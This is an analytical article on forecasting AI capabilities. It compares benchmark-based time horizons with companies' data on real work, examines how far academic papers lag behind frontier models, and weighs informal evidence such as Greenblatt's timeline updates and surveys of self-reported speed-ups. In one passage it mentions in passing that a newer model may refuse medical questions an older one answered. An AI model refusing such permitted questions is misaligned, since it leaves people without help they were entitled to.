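Naam quotes Benjamin Todd's AECI-based estimate of 30 to 40 hours without giving a success rate, which can change a horizon substantially. METR's horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was about 4 hours at 80% success and at least 16 hours at 50%. Naam's own ECI-based estimate for OpenAI's models is about nine hours at 80% success. If Todd's estimate also referred to 80%, the models he had in mind would have to be about ten index points ahead of OpenAI's. His estimate makes much more sense as a 50% horizon, since it is close to the 28 hours calculated here for Astra at that rate. The roughly fourfold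 gap between Todd's and Naam's figures would then reflect different success rates rather than a disagreement about capability.

### How such predictions did in 2025 backtests

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data, hiding the later results until the method has made its predictions. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested forecasting methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date. For each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups and predicted that group's results.

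They first asked how well other information about a model predicts a missing score, which is the problem a nowcaster faces. Release date alone gave a typical error (root mean square) of 14.6 percentage points, and the amount of training compute gave 10.2. The error fell to 6.8 using the first principal component of the model's scores on other benchmarks, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, did nearly as well, at 8.0.

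Pimpale and colleagues then compared full forecasts for the leading models. One-step methods go directly from release date or training compute to the benchmark score. Two-step methods first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it to the score. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Starting from | One step | Two steps, through Arena rating | Two steps, through principal component |
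|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

Using a general measure as an intermediate step helped in three of the four cases and did badly in the fourth. Few leading models remained in each test group, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

For their forecast, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Arena rating from release date and then benchmark score from Arena rating, because companies had largely stopped publishing training compute and not every model had all the benchmark results. They predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent program and 87% with the best available ones. The 33-point gap is more than three times the method's backtest error and reflects how much the test setup matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their own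 simple program and 62% with the best public one. A forecaster who fills in a missing score therefore needs to state which setup the score would come from. ECI scores tend to reflect strong setups, since Epoch takes each model's best result.

### Success rates on real work

Since September 2026, forecasters have also been able to check a horizon inferred from benchmarks against data from OpenAI. The data, which covered January to July when first published, shows how often coding agents succeed at tasks OpenAI's own researchers give them, grouped by how long a person would need. An AI classifier judged the outcomes by reviewing the sessions. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and its monthly trend left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, whereas METR's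 agents work alone.

OpenAI's November update extended the series to October with a revised method. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the new figures as covering tasks completed without human intervention. If so, the September and November series measure different things, and a forecaster should not combine them into one trend line.

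Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini Argon, but that chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show growth. Naam's 80% horizons of 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI come from these charts.

OpenAI's published percentages are enough for a rough check of the 16 minutes. METR's curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon h and the steepness b, and OpenAI gives success rates for two ranges of task length. Taking 2.8 hours as the middle of the two-to-four-hour range and 5.7 hours for the four-to-eight-hour range gives:

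| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Steepness b | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for 80% success, 16 minutes, matches Naam's exactly, although this calculation leaves out his adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and his data on shorter tasks. The match is partly luck, since 16 minutes is far below the range of the two data points. If success on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes. The 50% horizon would have changed only from 2.2 to 2.4 hours.

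At 50% success, Astra's inferred 28 hours is about 13 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. This gap between benchmarks and work is much smaller than the factor of 33 that Naam describes at 80%.

### What could produce the gap

Some of the gap comes from whose working time is counted. For METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people who knew the field but not the particular task. An insider may be ten times as fast as they were. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would explain nearly all of the gap at 50% success and leave a factor of about three at 80%. However, OpenAI's September report defines task length only as the estimated time a human would take. If its classifier estimated the time for an outsider, the correction should be smaller, and more of the gap needs another explanation.

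The tasks also differ. OpenAI's researchers give agents whatever work they want done, not only work that a program can score. In November, the agents' success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models. The rates were 72% for technical questions, 35% for launching training runs and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. METR's tasks probably resemble monitoring and technical questions more than building environments or writing serving code, at least in having a clear right answer.

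Ambiguous or impossible requests lower the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose that 15% of requests fail whatever their length, because the researcher left out something essential or a tool was broken. To reach 80% overall, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest. With b equal to 1, this cuts the 80% horizon by three quarters and the 50% horizon by only 30%. This could account for the factor of about three that remains at 80%, but Naam's 16-minute figure already includes an allowance for such failures, so the explanation works only if that allowance was too small.

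OpenAI's data excludes tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably removes many of the messiest ones, on which agents do worst. This makes the gap look smaller than it is, and the 50% horizon for all the tasks researchers request may be below 2.2 hours.

### Do the growth rates disagree as well?

If the gap is widening, as Naam argues, forecasters can't correct for it by dividing every benchmark horizon by 33. The rough calculation from OpenAI's percentages supports him at 80% success, where it gives a doubling time of 19 months instead of about four. At 50% success it gives five months, close to the 4.3 months implied by the ECI. The horizon lengths therefore differ at both success rates, but their growth rates clearly differ only at 80%.

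Both patterns can be true at once because the curve became flatter. Between March and October, agents improved greatly on tasks that take people several hours, but apparently much less on short tasks that they still sometimes failed. The 50% trend is useful for estimating how large a project an agent might finish with luck and a few retries. Deciding which work to hand over without checking it requires the 80% trend, or a stricter one, and OpenAI's figures show little sign of rapid progress there.

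OpenAI warns that its growth rates also depend on which tasks its researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). A shift towards easy work can look like progress. If monitoring tasks, which succeed 79% of the time, grew from 20% to 40% of all requests, and the rest were serving code tasks, which succeed 25% of the time, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. That 11-point rise is almost half of the 23-point rise OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours.

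The bias can also work in the opposite direction and hide real progress. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that users moved to longer and harder tasks as the company's coding agent improved. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but researchers may also have started delegating harder tasks of the same length. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was larger.

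The median researcher's daily use of agents also rose, from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October at OpenAI's list prices. Much of the increase came from running more agents at once. If agents also made more attempts or worked longer on each task, success rates rose partly because OpenAI spent more on each result.

METR's original data give some reason to expect similar growth on messy work. As Todd notes, METR rated its tasks for messiness, which includes features such as unclear goals. AI models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. But none of those tasks was as messy as original research, so the finding may not hold for work inside an AI company.

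For now, forecasters can reasonably use the ECI to estimate a missing METR result and make a separate estimate for real work, starting from the companies' own data. If they have to convert the METR estimate into one for real work, they could divide the 50% horizon by about 10 to 15, but the same divisor may not work at 80%.

### Index points have no fixed size

A more basic objection is that distances on a capability scale have no meaning of their own. In the ECI, they come from the assumed shape of the curve. With the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 80% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 80% to 94%. With a curve based on the normal distribution, another common choice, the second rise would have to reach 95% to count the same. AI models rank in the same order on that benchmark under both curves, and a handful of scores can't show which curve is right. Only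 the formula establishes that going from 130 to 140 is as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a given capability score means in absolute terms.

This objection has little effect on the conversion into time horizons for models within the measured range. The conversion requires only a stable relation between two sets of test results, and there is one in METR's data for the models it has measured. Stretching part of the ECI scale would bend the line, but the same ECI score would still correspond to the same number of hours. The objection matters for models beyond the measured range, such as Astra, because their estimates depend on the line staying straight, which depends on how the scale is spaced.

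The choice of benchmarks matters even more for claims about speed, such as that AI progress is steady at 15 points a year or that it accelerated in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Epoch later found that progress on the ECI, METR's time horizons and its own mathematics index had been faster since the arrival of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering). But the benchmarks changed at about the same time. Many of the newer ones test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at, and the longer tasks in METR's suite require similar skills. If the new tests separate these models more finely than the old tests separated their predecessors, and the formula does not fully correct for this, the same real progress will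 look faster on several measures at once.

Epoch's fourth measure, WeirdML, weakly supports the same conclusion. This machine-learning test, which allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The other three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

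Forecasters who use the index to detect changes in the pace of progress should also expect false alarms. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when progress was steady. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate, so a one-quarter jump in the index is not enough to justify a shorter doubling time.

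## Research papers and annual reports that are old when they appear

Academic papers supply much of the evidence. Many test AI on practical work, such as diagnosing patients or answering legal questions, which the benchmarks behind the ECI do not measure directly. But by the time a paper appears, better models than the one it tested are usually available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured this gap across thousands of papers in *Frontier Lag*.

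### How far behind the tested models are

Gringras and Salahshoor published their audit on 5 May 2026 and later revised it. They started from 112,303 records in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, with dates from January 2022 to April 2026. A language model selected the 18,574 papers that had tested a named language model on an applied task. It took the details from the abstracts and, for 4,766 papers, also from the full text. For each paper they calculated

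gap = ECI of the best model publicly available on the test date − ECI of the best model the paper tested

They had enough information to do this for 12,668 papers. In the revised version, the median gap is 10.45 points, and the gaps for the middle half of the papers range from 1.1 to 16.7 points. About one paper in six tested the best model available.

Gringras and Salahshoor preferred to measure the gap in index points rather than months because companies often release a strong and a weak model on the same day, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. They also estimate that the best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the 10.45-point gap corresponds to ten months of progress. A rougher calendar measure, which they used to check on papers their search had missed, has a median of 10.3 months. By the rule of thumb that five points equal one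 doubling of time horizon, the typical tested model had about a quarter of the best model's time horizon.

The test date is a weak point in the calculation, since only 18% of the full texts state it. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Other assumptions give quite different results:

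| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Equivalent in months | Growth of the gap (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 14 | 6.0 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 12 | 5.1 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 7 | 3.1 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 4 | 1.8 |

The most useful figure for a forecaster is the 14.84-point gap calculated with no assumed delay. It is roughly the gap on the day a paper comes out, when the forecaster can first read it, and it hardly depends on guesses about test dates. At that gap, the best model's time horizon is about eight times the tested model's.

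These figures may be too high. Among the 746 papers that state a usable test date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap is only 3.52 points, though researchers who report dates may be more careful in their choice of model. Many papers say only that they tested "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, even in papers from 2025. When they checked this against 189 papers whose full text named the model, the actual model was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 119 and worse in none. Leaving out every paper with an unspecified ChatGPT lowers the median from 10.45 to 7.49 points. Keeping those papers but assuming they used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time lowers it to 2.21.

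The gap grows by an estimated 4.07 points a year in the main analysis, about a third of the pace at which the best models improve, down from 5.53 in an earlier version. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 in 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 on. The dip probably reflects the long period in which GPT-4 was both the most common choice and close to the best available. The median gap was also larger for journal articles, at 12.63 points, than for preprints, which researchers post before peer review, at 2.91.

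*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. Across 5,775 publications, the average gap rose from four months in early 2023 to eighteen in the second quarter of 2026. The median gap was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints.

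Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag more to the choice of model than to the length of trials. They found that 62% of randomised trials had tested a model family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs. This argument is weaker than it looks because a slow trial is more likely to outlast its model, so excluding discontinued families also excludes many of the slowest trials. The comparison included only 22 trials.

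### Reading a paper about an older model

A forecaster should date a finding by the tested model's release date. Suppose a paper published in March 2026 reports that GPT-4o correctly diagnosed 55% of a set of difficult cases. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the paper describes what AI could do 22 months before publication. If newer models are at least as good at diagnosis, the best models of March 2026 could score at least 55% on the same cases with the same setup.

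An abstract may well say that AI gets almost half of the cases wrong, without limiting the claim to the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts generalize to AI in this way. The forecaster therefore has to look for the model's name in the methods section, which may give few other details about the model. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% of full texts state whether it was on.

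The more steeply results on this test rise with capability, the further above 55% the best models would score. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4o is at 1.77 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. GPT-5 should diagnose 94% of the cases if the slope is 3, and 75% if it is 1. If the paper also tested an older model, the forecaster can estimate the slope. For example, if GPT-4, at 1.60 on the scale, got 50%, the slope is 1.2 and the prediction for GPT-5 is 78%. If GPT-4 got 45%, the slope is 2.4 and the prediction is 91%. A five-point difference can easily arise by chance in a set of 200 cases, so the prediction needs a wide range, although the lower bound of 55% doesn't depend on the slope.

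Treating an old score as a lower bound assumes that newer models are no worse at the task, which isn't always true. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra worse than earlier models in many practical ways, and a new model may refuse medical questions that an older one answered. The bound also fails if the old score overstated the older model's ability. If the cases were in GPT-4o's training data, it may have memorized some of the answers, and its 55% score is weak evidence of how it would do with new patients.

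Published results that are a lower bound for the best models may still overstate the abilities of the models people use. A hospital, for example, may rely on a cheap or free model that is weaker than the one in the paper. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that a policy brief compiled from published results can therefore underestimate the best systems and overestimate the deployed ones.

A valid lower bound can be so far below the true value that it is nearly useless, especially if the researchers used a poor setup. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Opus 4.6 solves 80.8% of the problems. They estimate that nine successive downgrades, including switching to older models and removing tools, would reduce this to about 10%. They had direct measurements for only three of the nine steps, so the example mainly shows how losses multiply.

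Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether sceptical papers had tested weaker models than favourable ones and found no evidence that they had. After allowing for field, year and journal, the gap was 0.29 points smaller for papers with negative conclusions than for papers with positive ones, with an interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. A forecaster who discounts negative findings for their age should also discount positive ones, at least where they are cited as evidence of AI's limits.

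### METR's trials of developer productivity

The lower-bound rule is least reliable for studies of people working with AI, because the result also depends on what the people do. In a randomised trial with data from February to June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The trial covered 246 tasks, according to Domenic, a participant. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

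METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. Ten of the original developers returned, 47 new ones joined, and together they contributed more than 800 tasks. In its update of 24 February 2026, METR (2026) reported that AI now reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. But METR considers the data unreliable and is changing the design.

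The problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some did not finish all the tasks that METR assigned to the group without AI, and one developer finished none of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. The time spent on each task also became uncertain, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

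The missing tasks are likely to be the ones on which AI helps most, so METR regards its estimates as probable lower bounds on the time saved. One developer admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If a tenth of all tasks were like that and the trial included none of them, a true average saving of 23%, calculated as a geometric mean, would be measured as 4%.

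A forecaster can still compare the two results for the original group. Their tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first result and 0.82 times as long in the second, a fall of 31%. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that fall runs from 5% to 50%. This suggests that AI became more useful to these developers within a year. However, the first figure covers everyone in the original trial, and the second covers only the ten who came back. If those ten had always benefited more from AI than the others, better tools don't explain all of the fall. METR thinks a larger speed-up than in early 2025 is likely, partly because of its conversations with participants, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

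The direction of the change is therefore fairly credible, but its size is unknown, and the 19% slowdown should no longer count as an estimate for current tools. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts that drew a firmer conclusion, presenting the 18% as a new finding of higher productivity. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) made the opposite mistake. It reported that METR had been unable to repeat the trial, although METR had collected hundreds of tasks.

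The Next Web reports that METR published a survey in May instead. Surveys are quick and do not require anyone to give up AI, but they rely on self-assessment, which was wrong by 39 percentage points in the first trial.

### Interim updates to a yearly report

Governments rely heavily on reviews that summarise many studies, and these add a delay of their own. The International AI Safety Report is a yearly review for policymakers by more than 100 experts, with the backing of over 30 countries and several international organisations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025. By October, as PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* explains, the organisers had decided that the field was changing too quickly for one report a year, and they introduced shorter "Key Updates" on critical developments. (Medicine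 has a similar format in its living reviews, which researchers revise as new studies appear.)

The main trigger was the spread of reasoning models, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In January these models were new and their implications uncertain. By October, all major general-purpose models had training of this kind, and scores had risen sharply on several tests:

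| Test | Best result around the start of 2025 | Best result by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from over 100 fields) | about 5% | about 25% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | about 10% | about 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science questions) | about 75% | about 85% |

Bengio and colleagues note that these gains came mostly without larger training runs. A forecaster who read the January edition and then tracked only the size of training runs would have missed most of the gains.

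The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), dated 15 October, was much more recent than the January edition but still not current. Its latest time horizon, just over two hours, was from August and matches METR's original estimate for GPT-5. The newest evidence on this measure therefore took about two months to reach policymakers. Three months after the update was published, METR revised its GPT-5 estimate to 3.6 hours.

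The growth rate went out of date more slowly. The time horizon had risen from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August, which is at least 1.6 doublings in seven months, or one every four and a half months. METR's revised doubling time since 2023 is similar, at 131 days. A policymaker could have used the growth rate to update the October figure, with a wide margin of error.

The second Key Update followed on 25 November and dealt with risk management and technical safeguards, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). Capabilities thus had only one interim update that year, in October. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, describes that update as focusing on areas where the changes since January had been especially significant. This focus keeps an update short enough to write quickly, but the October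 date does not mean that the experts had re-examined every conclusion from January.

### Why slow studies are still worth waiting for

Gringras and Salahshoor advise using direct evaluations by organisations such as METR and Epoch AI, where these exist, rather than academic papers to judge what the best models can do. Slow studies are more valuable for questions on which quick evidence is misleading. Developers in the 2025 trial reported that AI was saving them a fifth of their time, when it was actually slowing them down by 19%. The 19% figure went out of date within about a year, but the finding that experienced people can misjudge even the direction of the effect is still a good reason to be careful with self-reports about newer tools.

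Some outcomes also can't be measured quickly. A benchmark can test whether a model names the right disease, but finding out whether patients do better when their doctor uses the model requires a trial with patients. In the review by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, only 2.5% of 11,628 publications were randomised trials or other controlled or prospective studies. For medical AI agents, the fastest-growing topic, there were seven such studies among 678 publications. A forecaster interested in these outcomes may have to start from a trial of an outdated model, because there is no newer one, and widen the range of the estimate.

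Better reporting would make that adjustment easier. Among randomised trials that named a model, half of the reports omitted the version tested, so readers can't tell exactly how old the findings are. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that two sentences in the methods section could usually cover the exact version, the reasoning mode and whether the paper claims to describe the best available AI. They plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, which will show whether reporting has improved.

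Bin Tareaf and colleagues also propose changing the trials. Researchers could commit in advance to testing the newest available model and switch if a better one appears, or they could treat the model as a replaceable part of the treatment. Switching models midway leaves fewer patients for each version, which makes its effect harder to estimate. But such a trial could show whether the benefit to patients grows as models improve, which a forecaster can't learn from a precise result for a single discontinued model.

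## Informal evidence: Ryan Greenblatt's estimates from GPT-5 to late 2026

A trial takes months, but a forecaster can try a new AI model on the day of its release. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests models himself and publishes his probabilities with his reasons, so readers can see how much his own experience changed his estimates. For example, he estimates the probability of full automation of AI research and development (R&D), the point at which removing every human from the work would slow it by only about 5%.

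### The August 2025 update

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. At the beginning of the year, he had thought companies might make very fast progress by greatly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), perhaps reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. A few weeks before the release, he predicted 2.75 hours for GPT-5 and said that more than six would be a sign of fast progress. METR first estimated 2 hours 17 minutes. Its January revision to 3.6 hours is above his prediction but well below six.

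Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. He thought AI R&D might speed up substantially once models could do month-long tasks with 80% success. He gave a 25% chance of reaching that level by the start of 2028, which would require a doubling every 96 days. From there, he expected automating research engineering to take well over a year, and automating the rest of AI R&D to take perhaps another 3 to 18 months. That left little time to automate all of AI R&D before 2029. His probability for 2033 fell less because the year's results also made him more confident that fairly fast growth would continue.

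A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked why this was not an overreaction to one release. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to match its competitors with the smallest possible model, to undercut Anthropic's prices or to avoid alarming the public, while it kept developing better models. Greenblatt replied that most of his update did not come from GPT-5, whose release had only prompted him to write up the year so far. His July notes support this, since they already mention that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were somewhat disappointing for anyone who expected very fast progress.

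The reader still has a point about GPT-5 itself. A company aiming for low cost would release a modest model whether or not it could build a much stronger one, so GPT-5's modest result is weak evidence against fast progress. Another reader, commenting on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* on the forum LessWrong, warned against giving too much weight to METR's time horizons, which are only one dataset. Greenblatt's reply doesn't address this concern, and his extrapolations to 2028 and beyond depend on that dataset.

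### Very large software tasks in early 2026

About six months later, Greenblatt reversed the change. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering, he raised the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to perhaps 26%, roughly where it had been at the start of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations. That alone didn't change his estimate much, since some models are bound to improve a lot on earlier ones, but then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again. He also expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026. His other evidence was demonstrations, such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own, and his own trials.

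For the trials, he wrote a program that coordinates AI agents and keeps them working, and spent one to two hours writing guidance. He gave the agents two software projects that might take people 3 to 30 person-years and whose results can be checked easily and with few resources. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, they beat or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, though with bugs and missing features. In the other, they were on course to produce something mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. The code quality was low, and he had to remind the agents of their priorities and nudge them to continue. On a hard AI research task, improving something already well optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

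Greenblatt thought the difference arose because agents can write tests for the software and keep improving it until it passes, so they can recover from most mistakes. He concluded that, as of 1 March, public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks that require no new ideas. He had expected this horizon to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought it was around 20 times as long and that well over 100 times was plausible. METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, so a factor of 20 gives about six working weeks, near the bottom of his range.

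He also listed evidence against shorter timelines. In many fields, agents have poor judgement, which is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability. They did a lot of stupid things when he tried to automate research projects. He decided that a better agent program would not close most of the gap between METR's tasks and his own, because real limits on the models' ability hold them back on METR's tasks. Most AI research also needs expensive experiments or good judgement, so he expected excellent performance on easily checked software alone to speed it up only moderately. His most striking result is therefore weaker evidence about 2028 than about software. He warned that his numbers were unstable and that a week of further thought had moved him somewhat towards later dates.

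### How much likelier is the evidence if capability has jumped?

An experience like this has no standard deviation, so a forecaster can't weight it by its precision. The alternative is a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the experience is under two hypotheses:

- likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if capability has jumped / probability if it has not
- new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

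A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p). Greenblatt's move from 25% to 15% multiplied his odds by 0.53, and the move from 15% to 26% multiplied them by 2. Each time, all the evidence from several months changed his odds by a factor of about two.

His old and new views of the gap can be used to show how a forecaster might update on a single result. If capability has not jumped, the horizon on easily checked software is 4 × 12 = 48 hours. If it has, the horizon is 20 × 12 = 240 hours. Suppose an agent finishes a project that would take a person three months, or about 500 hours. Under METR's success curve, with an assumed steepness of 1, the agent's chance of finishing is 240 / (240 + 500) = 32% after a jump and 48 / (48 + 500) = 9% without one, a likelihood ratio of 3.7. A forecaster who thought a jump 20% likely (odds of 0.25) should now think it 48% likely.

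If a second project succeeds and is independent of the first, the probability rises to 77%. Projects are rarely independent when the same person chooses them, runs the agents with the same program and judges the results. Forecasters also share evidence. For example, Greenblatt and Cotra both mention agents writing a C compiler, so adding Cotra's update to Greenblatt's would count that demonstration twice.

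The choice of tasks can weaken the evidence much more. Suppose the forecaster tried several independent projects of this length and reported only a success. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which gives:

| Attempts behind the reported success | Chance after a jump | Chance without a jump | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a jump, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
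| 1 | 32% | 9% | 3.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 86% | 37% | 2.3 | 37% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 84% | 1.2 | 23% |

A demonstration that spreads online may be the best of hundreds of attempts, so it should change an estimate very little unless success would have been nearly impossible before. Greenblatt's trials deserve more weight because he also described the disappointing ones. But he did not say which software he had the agents build, so outsiders can't check whether he picked unusually suitable projects.

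An agent's failure is weaker evidence when its user is less skilled at prompting. In the example, a failure by a skilled user's agent has a likelihood ratio of 0.74, which lowers the probability of a jump from 20% to 16%. If a beginner's agent succeeds only a quarter as often under either hypothesis, its failure has a ratio of 0.94 and should barely change the estimate, though its success still has the full ratio of 3.7. Complaints that a new model can't do something are therefore weak evidence unless the user knows how to get good work out of it.

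Forecasters can also mistake a user's growing skill for a better model. Opus 4.5 repeatedly skipped large parts of the work until Greenblatt improved his prompts and the program around it. Those improvements belong in an estimate of what the best systems can do now, but a forecaster who credits them to the newest model will overestimate how fast models are improving.

### Self-reported speed-ups

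From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their uplift from AI. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more *value* they produced, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

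Speed and value can differ because people take on work they would not have bothered with before. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project. Wording also made a large difference to the value estimates, and two questions that should have produced roughly equivalent answers did not. When the wording was the same, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, so a year of apparent progress was hardly larger than the gap between answers to differently worded questions.

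METR could do little to check whether the answers were true. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, which could bias the sample. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, and METR suspects this is because they knew about the overestimates in its 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating.

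Participants in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's speed-up by a factor of about 1.5. If the same bias still applied, the median estimate of a threefold speed-up would correspond to an actual speed-up of about twofold. Nobody knows whether it does, since people may have become better at judging AI's help or may now overestimate it by more.

Anthropic's staff gave similar reports. A reader's comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* cites the company's survey of 16 people about Opus 4.6, in which estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. For Claude Mythos Preview, the geometric mean was a fourfold speed-up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubts that the gains were this large, because the surveys were informal and biased towards the heaviest users.

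Greenblatt guessed in April that the true speed-up at Anthropic was about 1.55, as he explains in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By speed-up he means how much faster employees would have to work, in everything they do, for the company to be equally happy without AI. This is much lower than the figure people get by asking, as they naturally do, how much longer their current work would take without AI, because they have shifted towards tasks that suit AI. Thomas Kwa disagreed with such low figures in a note for METR in July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone.

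### The speed-up expected for 2026

In November, after METR published its study of Anthropic, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate was 1.9, but the two numbers measure different things, so the gap does not by itself show that Greenblatt was far too low.

In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt himself estimated that, as of the start of April, AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as productive and overall AI progress 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. These figures compare progress with and without AI tools, whereas METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's recent pace with its earlier pace, whatever the cause.

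Infobae reports METR's rough judgement that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. That share of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, so the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.7. (It would be slightly higher compared with a world with no AI tools at all, since AI already helped a little before October 2025.) The 1.7 figure is still well above Greenblatt's 1.2, but it covers only Anthropic and only well-specified tasks, and it includes six months after his estimate in which the models improved. METR also said it would not be surprised if the total acceleration were closer to 1.3, in which case the speed-up due to AI would be 1.24, almost the same as Greenblatt's figure. His estimate was probably too low for Anthropic, but METR's evidence does not show by how much.

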